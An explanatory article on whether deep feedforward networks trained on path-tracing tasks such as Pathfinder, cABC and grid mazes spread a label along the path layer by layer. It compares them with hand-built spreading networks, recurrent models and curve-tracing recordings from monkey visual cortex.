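# Do deep feedforward networks trained on path tracing spread a label layer by layer?

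## Path-tracing tasks and the question about deep networks

Path tracing means deciding whether two marked points lie on the same line, or whether a route connects them. An example is checking on a subway map that one coloured line runs between two stations. Two marks can be almost side by side on different curves, or at opposite corners of the picture on the same curve, so looking at one small patch isn't enough. A solver has to combine information along the path, which can bend.

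One method, called label spreading, is to label a starting point, pass the label to whatever touches it, and repeat until the label reaches the second mark or runs out of path. It suits a recurrent network, which applies the same connections at each time step, because repeating one local step often enough completes the task. But many of the artificial networks that solve path-tracing tasks are feedforward, meaning that each layer computes once and passes its result only to later layers. Such a network might still spread a label, moving it a little farther in each layer, or it might do something quite different, and it could reach high accuracy either way.

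### The tasks

Psychologists use a version of path tracing called curve tracing, in which a person looks at a few tangled curves and judges whether two marks lie on the same one. Neuroscientists adapt the task for monkeys by having them answer with an eye movement. The monkey looks at a small spot where one of two curves starts, and earns a reward for moving its eyes to the far end of that curve.

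*Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units* (Linsley, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced Pathfinder, a test for artificial networks based on curve tracing. Each image is 150 by 150 pixels and shows two long, curving contours made of short dashes, among several distractor contours a third as long. The network must answer yes if two white circles mark the two ends of the same long contour (a positive image), and no if they mark one end of each long contour (a negative image). The long contours have 6, 9 or 14 dashes, and there are a million images for each length.

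*Disentangling Neural Mechanisms for Perceptual Grouping* (Kim, Linsley and colleagues, 2019) introduced the "cluttered ABC" task, or cABC. It replaces the contours with two letters, and the network has to decide whether two marks lie on the same letter. The letters are rotated, sheared and pixelated, and they often overlap. Where their strokes cross, a label that simply spread from each pixel to the ones touching it would cover both letters, so cABC requires some knowledge of letter shapes on top of any tracing.

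In maze reachability, the task is only to decide whether a route exists. Ringel and de Bem (2018), in *Critical Percolation as a Framework to Analyze the Training of Deep Networks*, had a network label mazes as solvable or unsolvable. Each maze was a square grid of random black and white cells, with horizontal and vertical movement allowed along the black ones. The start was a small square at a random position, and the goal was a small square at the centre. They made each cell black with probability 0.593, the percolation threshold, which is the density at which connected regions first span a large grid. The typical difficulty of the problem grows with the size of the maze only at that density.

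In maze segmentation, the network must mark the route itself. Each input in the dataset of Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021), from *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, is a picture of a maze with a green start and a red end. The network must mark every pixel on the best route and no others, and one wrong pixel makes the whole answer wrong. The mazes come in three sizes (9×9, 11×11 and 13×13). The program that generates them carves passages by depth-first search, which never creates a loop, so exactly one route joins any two cells. This is convenient for the experimenter, but it also allows methods that would fail in a maze with loops. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) describes adding loops by opening each remaining wall with some fixed probability after the maze is carved.

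### Networks, and ways of looking inside them

Each layer of an image network is a grid of units, and each unit has a numerical value called its activation. In a convolutional layer, each unit computes its activation from a small neighbourhood in the previous layer, often three by three positions, using the same filter at every position. A unit's receptive field is the part of the input image that can affect it. Receptive fields grow with depth because a unit in layer two depends on several units in layer one, each of which depends on its own neighbourhood of the image.

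A large receptive field is necessary for path tracing but not sufficient. Schwarzschild and colleagues calculated that eight three-by-three convolutions cover their small mazes and twelve cover the large ones, yet accuracy kept rising beyond an effective depth of 20. (Effective depth is the number of layers applied in sequence, counting a repeated layer each time it is applied.) The measured receptive field can also be much smaller than the network's depth suggests. In *Cyclic Orthogonal Convolutions for Long-Range Integration of Features*, Freddi, Garcia and colleagues (2020) measured how strongly a small change in each pixel would alter a unit's activation. Their standard convolutional network needed 18 layers to approach the spread that a network of their own design reached in three.

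Most of the deep networks in this story are residual networks, or ResNets. A ResNet consists of blocks, and each block computes a correction and adds it to the representation that it received. In symbols, with *h* for the representation and *G* for what the block computes,

*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + *G*ₗ(*h*ₗ₋₁).

The addition made very deep networks trainable. ResNets with 152 layers won the 2015 ImageNet image recognition competition, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *Residual Networks*. The addition is also convenient for path tracing, because whatever early layers compute about where the path runs can stay in the representation while later layers build on it. In an ordinary ResNet, every block has its own parameters, which is why *G* has a subscript. With weight sharing, several layers use the same parameters, and the subscript disappears.

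Researchers mainly use two tools to find out what a trained network is doing. One is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read a chosen property from the activations of one layer. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the output of each of the four blocks in an image-recognition ResNet. The classifiers identified the object in 81.6% of test images after the first block, and in 86.9%, 89.8% and 90.6% after the next three. The results were nearly the same for a network that repeated a single block. On a maze, a probe could test whether a given cell connects to the start. A layer's reach is the greatest distance along the path at which its probe still succeeds.

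A probe can find information in a layer even if the rest of the network doesn't use it. The second tool, intervention, addresses this weakness by changing some activations and observing what changes in later layers and in the output. In *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, Arnold and Gröbner (2026) used interventions on a network called BEiT to look for the internal computations that govern which part of an image it treats as figure and which as background.

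### Why anyone expected recurrence

In primates, recurrent circuits seem to do this kind of grouping. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, call the evidence for recurrent computation in the primate brain unequivocal. The wiring of visual cortex contains cycles, neural responses change over time in ways that fit recurrent processing, and experimenters can disturb perception by intervening just when feedback signals arrive. Recordings and behaviour during curve tracing also suggest recurrence. People trade accuracy against reaction time as the ends of a curve lie farther apart, as one would expect if something has to travel along the curve.

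Kim and colleagues went further and proposed that links between neurons within one area group the pieces of a contour, while links from higher areas back to lower ones pick whole objects out of clutter. The general expectation persists in recent work. *AdaLoop* (2026) hypothesizes that recurrence helps most where each update depends on the previous one, for example when reachability spreads through a maze.

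Deep feedforward networks then solved the tasks anyway, though not all at once. Linsley and colleagues began with 15 small feedforward networks, whose main processing stage had one, three or five layers. With one layer they stayed at chance on 9 and 14 dashes, and of the five-layer networks only the one with the largest filters came close on 14. The results for larger networks, in that study and in the one that introduced cABC, were these:

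| Network | 14-dash Pathfinder, Linsley and colleagues | 14-dash Pathfinder, Kim and colleagues | Hard cABC, Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | not solved | not solved | solved |
| ResNet-50 | not solved | solved | not solved |
| ResNet-152 | solved | solved | not solved |
| U-Net | solved | not solved | solved |

In 2018, the 152-layer network was the only one of the three ResNets to manage 14 dashes. Three other feedforward networks also succeeded. They were the U-Net in the table, which shrinks the image and then enlarges it again, and two other networks designed to label individual pixels.

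The two Pathfinder columns disagree. ResNet-50 failed with 900,000 training images in the first study and succeeded with about 54,000 in the second, while the U-Net succeeded in the first and failed in the second. The second study stopped training by a different rule and picked the best of 20 runs over four learning rates, whereas the first picked the best of five. ResNet-50's success shows that it had the capacity to solve the task, so its earlier failure presumably came from the training. The cABC column supports that reading, because ResNet-50 solved the hard version once Kim and colleagues gave it four times as many images. Lüddecke and Ecker (2020), in *CNNs Efficiently Learn Long-Range Dependencies*, then reported that a single narrow ResNet, with few channels per layer, performed on par with the recurrent models on both Pathfinder and cABC.

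None of this settles how the feedforward networks solve the task, though there are hints that they do it differently. Kim and colleagues collected 20 human judgements for every image and measured how well each network's confidence matched the pattern of human successes and mistakes. On hard Pathfinder images, a recurrent network accounted for 72% of the explainable variance, ResNet-152 for 43% and ResNet-50 for 23%, although all three solved the task. This evidence is suggestive but weak, since two networks could use the same tracing procedure and still make mistakes on different images because they detect dashes differently. *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives a reason for caution from a related task, in which a network has to track a changing state over a series of glimpses. Only recurrent networks could handle series longer than those in training, and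 the paper's explanation is that the others can learn shortcuts.

There is also evidence against the opposite suspicion, that feedforward networks cannot group by continuity at all. *I Walk the Line* (2026) reports that some attention heads in a variety of vision transformers track the continuation of a line across patch boundaries. Attention heads are the components that move information between image patches.

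### What a network can express and what it learns

The contrast between recurrent and feedforward networks is less sharp than it first looks. Take a recurrent network that updates its state by a fixed rule *F*, with the image *x* available throughout:

*h*ₜ = *F*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*), for *t* = 1, …, *T*.

Unrolling the recurrence turns the *T* time steps into the *T* layers of a feedforward network. The layers all have the same parameters, and the network computes exactly the same thing as the recurrent one. As van Bergen and Kriegeskorte explain, any recurrent computation that finishes in a finite number of steps has an equivalent feedforward network of this kind. These unrolled networks are a special case of a much larger family of feedforward networks, whose layers can have different parameters, *F*₁ to *F*ₜ.

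ResNets are particularly close to this special case. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte cite a proof by Liao and Poggio that a ResNet whose blocks share their weights is formally equivalent to a recurrent network. ResNets with shared weights did about as well as ordinary ones on standard image benchmarks. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that recurrent and feedforward networks of equal effective depth were also almost equally accurate on mazes.

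The equivalence between recurrent and feedforward networks has limits in both directions. A long recurrent computation may unroll into a feedforward network too deep to build. Most deep feedforward networks do not fold into a recurrent one, because folding works only where one function can replace several layers.

The equivalence shows that some set of weights would make a deep ResNet solve Pathfinder by the unrolled tracing procedure, but training may find a different solution. Ringel and de Bem provide an unusually clean example, because they wrote down by hand a set of weights with which their feedforward network solves every maze by spreading activity from the start, given enough layers. They then trained the same architecture, with 16 layers, on 16×16 mazes. When all the starting weights were positive, three of seven runs found a version of the spreading solution, with an error of about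 9% against a baseline of 50%. When they allowed negative weights, none of 14 runs got below 44%. Those networks had learned a correlation (mazes with many white cells near the centre are less likely to be solvable) and ignored the starting point. Every run on 32×32 mazes ended the same way. The network was very thin, with one number per cell in each layer, and modern ResNets are much easier to train, so its failure rate is a poor guide to theirs. The experiment still shows that a network can fail to learn a solution that its architecture can express.

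### Two separate claims

"The network runs an unrolled tracing procedure" bundles together two claims that can be true or false independently:

- (a) A label advances along the path from layer to layer, so that deeper layers have marked points at a greater path distance from the start.
- (b) Successive layers perform the same operation.

Both claims hold in the network with hand-written weights. Every layer applies the same rule, switching on any black cell next to one that is already on, so the active region grows outward from the start. Both can also hold in a trained recurrent network, where the second is true by construction. In *MazeNet* (2024), a recurrent maze solver, exploratory paths grow out from the points to be connected and stabilize once they meet.

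The same operation can also repeat without any label advancing. Suppose each layer closes every open cell that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the end. In a maze without loops, repeating this removes the dead ends until only the route is left. No label has travelled from the start to the end, and there is no particular layer at which the middle of the route was reached.

Both claims probably fail for CycleNet, a network designed by Freddi and colleagues. After an initial convolution, it has a single cycle of three convolutions, each running along a different pair of axes (width and height, width and feature, height and feature), so the layers differ by design. At the end of the cycle, every unit can depend on the whole image. CycleNet reached up to nearly 100% accuracy on Pathfinder. Freddi and colleagues did not look for a moving label inside it, but so few layers leave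 little room for a label to advance dash by dash along a contour of 14 dashes.

Finally, a label can advance through layers that differ from one another. In one such stack, each layer passes the label in only one direction, such as right, up, up, then left, with no repeating order. Given enough layers, the label still reaches the end of the route, even though no rule describes the whole stack. If the directions followed a fixed cycle of four, no layer would do the same as the one before it, but each block of four layers would repeat the previous block. Whether claim (b) is true of a network can therefore depend on how many layers are counted as one step.

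## How a stack of layers can spread a label along a path

Label spreading needs only one simple rule. For example, in a grid maze, each cell is either open or a wall, and moves go up, down, left or right. At layer 0, only the marked starting cell has the label. At each later layer, an open cell has the label if that cell or one of its four neighbours had it at the previous layer. Walls never have it.

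To write this as a formula, let *m*(*i*) be 1 if cell *i* is open and 0 if it is a wall. Let *N*(*i*) stand for cell *i* together with its four neighbours, and let *x*ₙ(*i*) be 1 if cell *i* has the label at layer *n* and 0 otherwise. Then

*x*ₙ(*i*) = *m*(*i*) · max { *x*ₙ₋₁(*j*) : *j* in *N*(*i*) }.

Taking the maximum copies the label from any neighbour that has it, and multiplying by *m*(*i*) keeps the label off the walls. *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms* (Veličković, Ying and colleagues, 2019) gives the same rule for any network of linked points, as the update step of breadth-first search, the standard way of exploring outward from a starting point. In image processing, taking the maximum over neighbours is called dilation. *MorphPool* (2022) shows that max pooling, a common type of layer that takes the largest value in a small window, is a special case of dilation.

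After *n* layers, the label covers exactly the open cells within path distance *n* of the start. This is true at layer 0, where the only such cell is the start. Suppose it is true at layer *n* − 1. Any cell labelled at layer *n* is at most one step from a cell labelled at layer *n* − 1, so its distance is at most *n*. Conversely, an open cell at distance *n* has an open neighbour at distance *n* − 1, which already has the label and passes it on. So a network that works this way needs as many layers as there are steps between the two marks.

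### A serpentine maze

Consider a 7 by 7 grid whose open cells form one winding corridor. Rows 1, 3, 5 and 7 are open all the way across. Rows 2, 4 and 6 are wall except for a single cell that joins the rows above and below, on the right, then the left, then the right again. That makes 31 open cells. With the start in the top left corner, the label reaches each cell at the layer shown here (■ is a wall):

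| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 | Col. 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Row 2 | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | 7 |
| Row 3 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Row 4 | 15 | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ |
| Row 5 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
| Row 6 | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | 23 |
| Row 7 | 30 | 29 | 28 | 27 | 26 | 25 | 24 |

The far end of the corridor is in the bottom left corner, only six rows below the start, but the label takes 30 layers to reach it.

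A serpentine fills about half the cells of any square grid, so doubling the side of the grid roughly quadruples the number of layers needed. The required depth grows more slowly for random mazes. Ringel and de Bem used results from percolation theory to estimate that, for the mazes in their study, depth needs to grow as the side length to the power 1.2. On that estimate, doubling the side multiplies the typical depth by about 2.3.

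### What each layer needs

To carry out one step, a layer needs the labels from the previous layer, the map of open cells, and a threshold that keeps each label clearly on or off.

Ringel and de Bem built a network with hand-written weights that has all three. Each layer receives the previous layer's output and a fresh copy of the maze. For every cell, the layer adds up the activity of that cell and its four neighbours and multiplies the sum by a gain λ. At the setting where the arithmetic is simplest, it then subtracts 5.5λ and, if the cell is open, adds 5λ. The total for a wall cell is −0.5λ or lower, even if all five cells have the label. The total for an open cell is about −0.5λ if none of the five cells has the label and about +0.5λ if one does. A sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, turns these totals into values near 0 or near 1.

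The gain has to be at least about 9.7 because a sigmoid never outputs exactly zero. Every unlabelled cell keeps a trace of activity, and in an open area five traces add up. When Ringel and de Bem set the gain 0.227 too low, the label spread correctly through layer 19, but at layer 20 a faint false label appeared in a large open area far from the true one. By layer 23 the false label was at full strength, and it then spread like the real one. A false label can therefore make an unsolvable maze look solvable. The serpentine would not develop a false label at this gain, because its cells have at most two open neighbours and the traces die away.

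Without a threshold, the label fades. Suppose each layer replaced a corridor cell's activity with the average of itself and its two neighbours in the corridor. The activity that first reached the far end of the serpentine, at layer 30, would have (1/3)³⁰ of its original strength, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. An earlier path-finding network, inspired by biology, had this problem. Kulvicius, Herzog and colleagues (2020) tested it on large mazes in *Generation of Paths in a Maze using a Deep Network without Learning* and found no settings that worked on grids above 500 by 500. The activity either fell to numerical zero or flattened into plateaus.

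Taking the maximum avoids the problem, because one labelled neighbour has the same effect as four. Training results partly support this. Veličković and colleagues trained networks to imitate breadth-first search and a shortest-path algorithm together, step by step, on graphs of 20 points. On graphs of 100 points, the network that took a maximum over neighbours predicted reachability with 99.92% accuracy, averaged over steps, compared with 27.17% for the one that took a mean. This comparison makes the mean look worse than it is, though, since every version could learn the spreading rule when it was the only task.

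The map can reach later layers in two ways. A residual network can carry it forward in the representation, as long as no block overwrites it, or the designer can feed it in again. *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes a version of the second method called recall. At the start of every repetition, the network joins the input to its current state and then compresses the result back to the original size.

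Recall makes a large difference to recurrent maze solvers. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) reports an experiment in which networks ran for 50 iterations and then had their internal state replaced with the state from a different maze. Networks with recall still solved the original maze with near perfect accuracy, while those without it never recovered. Access to the map explains part of this, but the bare spreading rule would have failed even with the map, because it never removes a label from an open cell. False labels left over from the other maze would have stayed and spread. The networks with recall must therefore also have been erasing mistakes.

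### A maze network with no training

Kulvicius and colleagues built a path-finding network almost entirely out of max pooling. It has no adjustable weights, so there is nothing to train. Every layer does the same three things:

1. It replaces each cell's value with the largest value in the surrounding 3 by 3 window.
2. It adds 1 at the starting cell and a huge negative number at every wall.
3. It sets all negative values to zero, which clears the walls.

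The start gains 1 at every layer, and the value of each cell behind the front rises with it. After *n* layers, a cell at distance *d* has the value *n* + 1 − *d*, or zero if the front hasn't reached it. The values in the last layer therefore show when the label arrived at each cell. Starting at the goal and repeatedly moving to the neighbour with the highest value traces a shortest path back to the start. *Finding optimal paths using networks without learning* (Kulvicius, Herzog and colleagues, 2022) presents a later version that uses weighted pooling and produces the same solutions as breadth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm, which handles steps of unequal weight.

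A 3 by 3 window includes the diagonal neighbours, so this network's label can cut corners. In the serpentine it cuts all six and reaches the far end after 24 layers instead of 30. The predicted arrival time will be wrong unless path distance counts the moves that a layer allows.

The network is also a literal example of unrolled recurrence. Kulvicius and colleagues compared a stack of 2,000 pooling layers with a single pooling layer applied 2,000 times, each time to its own previous output. On the same graphics card, the stack took 2.4 seconds and the repeated layer took 117 seconds. The difference came from passing data between the card and the main processor.

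On real maps, a layer count between 1.5 and 2 times the side length of the grid was usually enough. A dense artificial maze of 101 by 101 cells took 450 layers.

### Why outward growth is not evidence of spreading

In convolutional networks, information about the start extends farther out in deeper layers whatever algorithm the network uses, so finding this pattern in a trained network doesn't show that it spreads a label.

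*Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) calculates that three 3 by 3 convolutions give a unit a 7 by 7 receptive field. By the same arithmetic, six give it a 13 by 13 receptive field. After six layers, the receptive field of a unit at the start of the serpentine corridor therefore covers the whole grid, including the corridor's far end. For a unit at the centre of the grid, three layers are enough. Before layer 6, nothing at the far end can affect the unit at the start, so no training could make that unit indicate whether the two are connected. From layer 6 onward, the receptive field no longer rules this out. A network that spreads a label along the corridor still needs another 24 layers, though one with a different algorithm might need fewer.

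Graph neural networks pass information along the links of a graph. When a network has too few layers for information to travel as far as the task requires, researchers call the failure under-reaching. *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications* (2020) defines a task's problem radius as the range over which points need to interact, and a network needs at least that many layers. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) proves this limit, provided that the information attached to each link is itself local.

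If the graph links only neighbouring open cells, this distance is the path distance, and the limit for the serpentine is 30 layers. An image network's convolutions also pass information through the pixels that depict walls, so its limit depends on straight-line distance. In transformers with all-to-all attention, every position can receive information from every other in one layer, so under-reaching never occurs, according to *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025).

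Some outward growth appears even in untrained networks. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much each input pixel affects a unit several layers up. The influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve, because a central pixel has many routes through the layers to the unit and a pixel at the edge has few. The curve's width grows with the square root of the number of layers. Luo and colleagues derived this for simplified networks, including ones with random weights, and confirmed it in simulations.

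For 3 by 3 filters with equal weights, their formula gives a standard deviation of two cells after six layers and four cells after 24. On a grid without edges, a pixel six rows away has 1/141 of the influence of the central pixel after six layers. A layer-by-layer plot of this influence would show a patch growing steadily outward, even though the network could not distinguish a corridor from a wall.

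The order of arrival is much more informative. In the serpentine, the right end of row 1 is six columns from the start, and the left end of row 3 is two rows below the start. The receptive field of the unit at the start takes in the left end of row 3 at layer 2 and the right end of row 1 at layer 6. A spreading label reaches them in the opposite order, arriving at the right end of row 1 at layer 6 and the left end of row 3 at layer 14. If a probe finds the connection to the right end of row 1 several layers before the connection to the left end of row 3, receptive-field growth doesn't explain the order.

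The two accounts predict the same arrival times along a straight corridor, so gently curving contours are a poor test. Paths that double back are the best test. Timing matters as well as order, because a network that joined longer and longer segments would also connect points in order of path distance, but in far fewer layers.

### Changing the speed of the front

So far the front has moved one cell per layer. Several ordinary features of image networks could change that.

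The simplest case is a block that contains more than one step. Suppose a residual block has two 3 by 3 convolutions, each followed by a threshold and with access to the map. The front can then advance two cells per block, and the serpentine takes 15 blocks. Someone who recorded only the output of each block would see the label jump two cells at a time, although the algorithm hadn't changed. If the front moves *s* cells per block, a path of *D* steps needs *D*/*s* blocks, rounded up.

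Kulvicius and colleagues kept their windows at 3 by 3 because activity in a larger one could jump over an obstacle. With 5 by 5 max pooling on the serpentine, the label jumps across the wall from row 1 to row 3 in one layer. It reaches row 7 after three layers, and would do so even if all three joining cells were blocked. To use the larger window correctly, a layer has to check the cells in between, counting a label two cells to the right only if there is an open route from there within the window. A block with enough hidden units could do this, but a single maximum can't.

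Downsampling replaces each small patch of the grid with one coarser cell, which shortens every path. *Value Iteration Networks* (2016) introduced a well-known family of neural planners that repeatedly update a map of how valuable each position is, so that information about the goal travels outward. The paper includes a version that first plans on a map shrunk by a factor *d*. Information then crosses the map *d* times faster, with some loss of accuracy, and this version did better on 28 by 28 maps.

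Shrinking the serpentine by a factor of two shows how a coarser map loses accuracy. Each coarse cell covers up to four of the original ones. If a coarse cell counts as open when any of its original cells is open, then every coarse cell is open, the walls disappear, and the far end is three steps away. If all the original cells have to be open, the corridor breaks into pieces. Storing which sides of each coarse cell are open solves both problems, and the label can then follow the true route in 15 coarse steps. *Value Iteration Networks on Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2019) takes a similar approach, giving the cells of its coarser maps additional learned features to make up for the lost detail.

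A network can also start a label at each mark. In *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata*, Earle, Togelius and colleagues (2023) hand-wrote weights for a single convolution that does this when applied repeatedly, with one channel for each label. In the serpentine, the two labels would meet after 15 layers, at the single open cell of row 4. If a later stage can read the whole grid at once, those 15 layers are enough for a yes or no answer. If the answer has to appear at one of the marks, the result needs another 15 layers to travel back. Earle and colleagues draw the route in a similar way, working outward from the meeting point and using a count of how long each cell has had a label.

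### When the path is longer than the depth allows

A spreading network with too few layers can miss a connection between two marks, but it never classifies unconnected marks as connected. With 20 layers, the label in the serpentine stops at the fifth cell of row 5, ten steps short of the end, so the network wrongly classifies the marks as unconnected. Ringel and de Bem state that their own network, at depth *d*, labels every unsolvable maze correctly, but a solvable one only if the shortest path has at most *d* steps. A trained network that spreads a label one cell per layer should therefore have a sharp cut-off in path distance, with misses beyond it and no increase in false alarms.

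*An Introduction to Deep Morphological Networks* (2019) deals with the same mismatch between a fixed depth and a task that needs a varying number of steps. It includes a layer based on reconstruction, the image-processing term for repeated dilation within a mask. The number of repetitions differs from one image to the next, so the layer performs just one as an approximation.

Extra depth can help neural planners a great deal on long routes. *Value Iteration Networks* states that a goal *L* steps away needs at least *L* updates, because with fewer the goal's location has no effect on the chosen action. In *Highway Value Iteration Networks* (2024), increasing the depth from 60 to 300 layers raised the success rate by 69 percentage points on 25 by 25 mazes with routes of 130 to 230 steps. A planner with less built-in structure stayed below 3% on those routes and gained little from added depth,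 so having enough layers doesn't guarantee that a network will use them to spread information.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, report that the original value iteration network's success rate on 35 by 35 mazes fell to zero for routes longer than 60 steps. They attribute this to limited depth and to an update rule that was the same at every position, whether or not there was a wall. Their network adjusts the rule to the local map, and with 5,000 layers it handled routes of 1,800 steps in 100 by 100 mazes. They trained it to output the correct move at intermediate layers as well as at the last one, but only at layers at least as deep as the route was long.

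## Spreading recorded in visual cortex and recurrent networks

Researchers have recorded labels spreading along paths in monkey brains and in several recurrent networks. These recordings show what a spreading label looks like, although none of the systems is a deep feedforward network. The recorded fronts are less regular than the serpentine's table of arrival times.

### Curve tracing in monkeys

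The monkey recordings come from the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Each V1 neuron has a small receptive field. The monkey keeps its gaze on the fixation point, at the start of the target curve, until it answers. A neuron's receptive field falls on the target curve in some trials and on the second curve, the distractor, in others.

The neuron's first response is the same in both cases, and it responds more strongly to the target curve only later. Mollard, Wacongne and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks that learn multi-step visual routines with reinforcement learning*, give a delay of 130 milliseconds for one set of recordings. Brosch, Neumann and Roelfsema (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning of Linking and Tracing Contours in Recurrent Neural Networks*, give about 150 milliseconds.

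The enhancement appears first near the fixation point and spreads outward along the curve, taking roughly 50 milliseconds per receptive field according to Brosch and colleagues. *Layer-specificity in the effects of attention and working memory on activity* describes this speed as comparable to that of people tracing curves. Neurons stay enhanced after the spread has moved past them, so the whole target curve ends up labelled. Schmid and Neumann (2025), in *A model of thalamo-cortical interaction for incremental binding in mental contour-tracing*, use this persistence to rule out a spotlight of attention moving along the curve, which would enhance only one stretch at a time.

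The enhancement also follows the monkey's choices, so when a monkey groups the wrong pieces of line, the enhancement appears on those pieces. In a harder version of the task, the colour of the fixation point indicates which of two markers begins the target curve. The enhancement appears at the correct marker after 159 milliseconds and on the curve after 229 milliseconds. The spread therefore begins wherever the search for the correct marker ends. These correlations leave open whether the monkey's answer depends on the enhancement in V1.

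Only some V1 neurons carry the enhancement. They are most common in layers 2, 3 and 5 of the cortex's six layers of cells, while most neurons that simply represent the image are in layers 4 and 6. V1 therefore seems to keep the label and the map of the curves side by side, as the spreading rule requires.

### Networks trained by reward

Brosch and colleagues tested whether a network would learn this strategy from reward alone. They drew two curves of up to five pixels each on a 5 by 5 grid, with a green marker on each curve and a red cue on one of them. The network had to choose the green marker on the cued curve. It received a reward only for a correct choice, so the training signal contained no information about the pixels between the cue and the marker.

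Their learning rule, RELEARNN, compares the reward with the reward the network predicted. A second set of units passes a signal backward from the chosen marker to measure how strongly each unit influenced the choice. Each connection then changes according to the prediction error, that influence and the activity on either side of it.

In the trained networks, the spreading takes place in a "linking layer" with units for every pixel. A unit receives excitation *E* from its own pixel and modulatory input *M* from neighbouring units and from a higher layer. Modulatory input can only amplify, and the two combine as

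*E* · (1 + γ*M*),

where γ is a constant. After training, inhibition from the same pixel roughly cancelled *E*, so a pixel alone hardly activated its unit, but an active neighbour tipped the balance. At a blank position *E* is zero, and so is the product, however active the neighbours are. This is why the label cannot cross a gap. Multiplying by *E* has the same effect as multiplying by *m*(*i*) in the spreading rule.

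All 12 networks learned the task, after 164,000 trials on average, and the enhancement took longer to reach pixels farther from the red cue. One trained network solved 97% of random examples with five-pixel curves and 81% with six-pixel curves, which were longer than any in training. Brosch and colleagues had connected each linking unit only to its neighbours, which made local spreading the obvious solution. When they also tried linking layers in which every unit connected to every other, the strongest connections after training were still between adjacent pixels.

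Mollard and colleagues moved to a 15 by 15 grid. Each layer of their 2024 network has a feedforward group of units, which represents the image, and a recurrent group, which exchanges signals with neighbours and other layers, but only where the matching feedforward unit is active. Training began with curves of three pixels and added a pixel each time a network reached 85% accuracy, up to nine pixels. All 24 networks succeeded, after 19,000 trials on average.

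When the image appeared, the recurrent units did not yet distinguish the two curves. Enhanced activity then spread from the red pixel at the start of the target curve, and in one example it covered the whole curve by step 40. Mollard and colleagues defined the arrival time as the moment when the difference between target and distractor passed 70% of its maximum. It was later for pixels seven places along the curve than for pixels two places along. To measure the size of the effect, they used a modulation index,

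MI = (*T* − *D*) / ((*T* + *D*)/2),

where *T* and *D* are the responses to target and distractor. The average was 1.18, which means that target pixels evoked almost four times as much activity as distractor pixels. The index was usually smaller in V1, where the recordings included neurons that tracing does not affect.

The networks needed at least 2 time steps to reach 85% accuracy on five-pixel curves and at least 13 on nine-pixel curves, an increase of more than one step per added pixel. This is probably because activity at the far end of the curve has to build up before the network's output is reliable. Accuracy over time is therefore an imperfect measure of how far the activity has spread.

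In both studies, networks without the recurrent connections failed on curves longer than three pixels. These networks had too few layers to perform each step of the spreading in a separate layer, so their failure is weak evidence about whether a ResNet with 152 layers needs recurrence to trace longer curves.

In another experiment, Brosch and colleagues trained the same kind of network to detect a row of aligned bars among randomly oriented ones. The recurrent version used its recurrent connections, and its units developed a delayed enhancement like the one in V1. A purely feedforward version also learned the task, so a recurrent network can spread activity on a task that doesn't require it.

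### Why the front changes speed

The front of enhanced activity in V1 changes speed as it advances. In an experiment by Pooresmaeili and colleagues, monkeys traced a target curve that came close to a distractor curve at one point. Narrowing the gap delayed the enhancement only in neurons with receptive fields beyond that point. *How the visual brain can learn to parse images* (Mollard, Bohte and Roelfsema, 2026) presents a network that reproduces this result.

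The network implements a version of the "growth-cone" hypothesis. Higher visual areas have larger receptive fields and longer connections, so a label can spread faster there. But a large receptive field may cover both curves, and the label would then spread to the distractor. According to the hypothesis, the label spreads at the coarsest scale whose receptive fields contain only the target.

The network has four scales, with receptive fields 1, 3, 9 and 27 pixels wide. At each scale, a feedforward unit switches on only if the pixels in its receptive field are connected and lie in a straight line. The recurrent unit at the same position can carry the label only while that feedforward unit is on. A nearby distractor or a sharp bend switches off the coarse units, so the label has to continue at a finer scale.

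The label's speed depends on the scale at which it spreads. Suppose each step moves the label by one receptive field, which is 27 pixels wide at the coarsest scale and 1 pixel wide at the finest. With nothing nearby, the label would cover a straight curve of 81 pixels in 3 steps at the coarsest scale, compared with 81 steps at the finest. If a distractor runs close to the middle 27 pixels and forces the label down to the finest scale there, the total is 1 + 27 + 1 = 29 steps. A plot of the front's position over time would show a jump, a slow climb and another jump.

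A real front therefore need not advance by a constant amount per step. Along any one curve, the label never reaches a farther point before a nearer one, though it may reach many points at once. But it may reach a point 40 pixels along an isolated curve before a point 10 pixels along a crowded one, so averaging arrival times over many images could hide a front that moves in order along each curve.

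The hypothesis also explains why people take about the same time to trace a curve from near or far. Moving closer makes the curve longer in the visual field but widens the gaps between curves in the same proportion. Mollard and colleagues compared their multiscale network with the reaction times of people judging whether two dots lay on the same two-dimensional shape. The network explained 55% of the variance for scrambled shapes, out of a possible 67%, and 15% for objects from photographs, out of a possible 24%. *Serial grouping of 2D-image regions with object-based attention in humans* found that the growth-cone model predicted reaction times very well for scrambled cartoons and outlines, but less well for detailed cartoons and colour pictures. Lines and textures inside an object apparently also change the speed of spreading.

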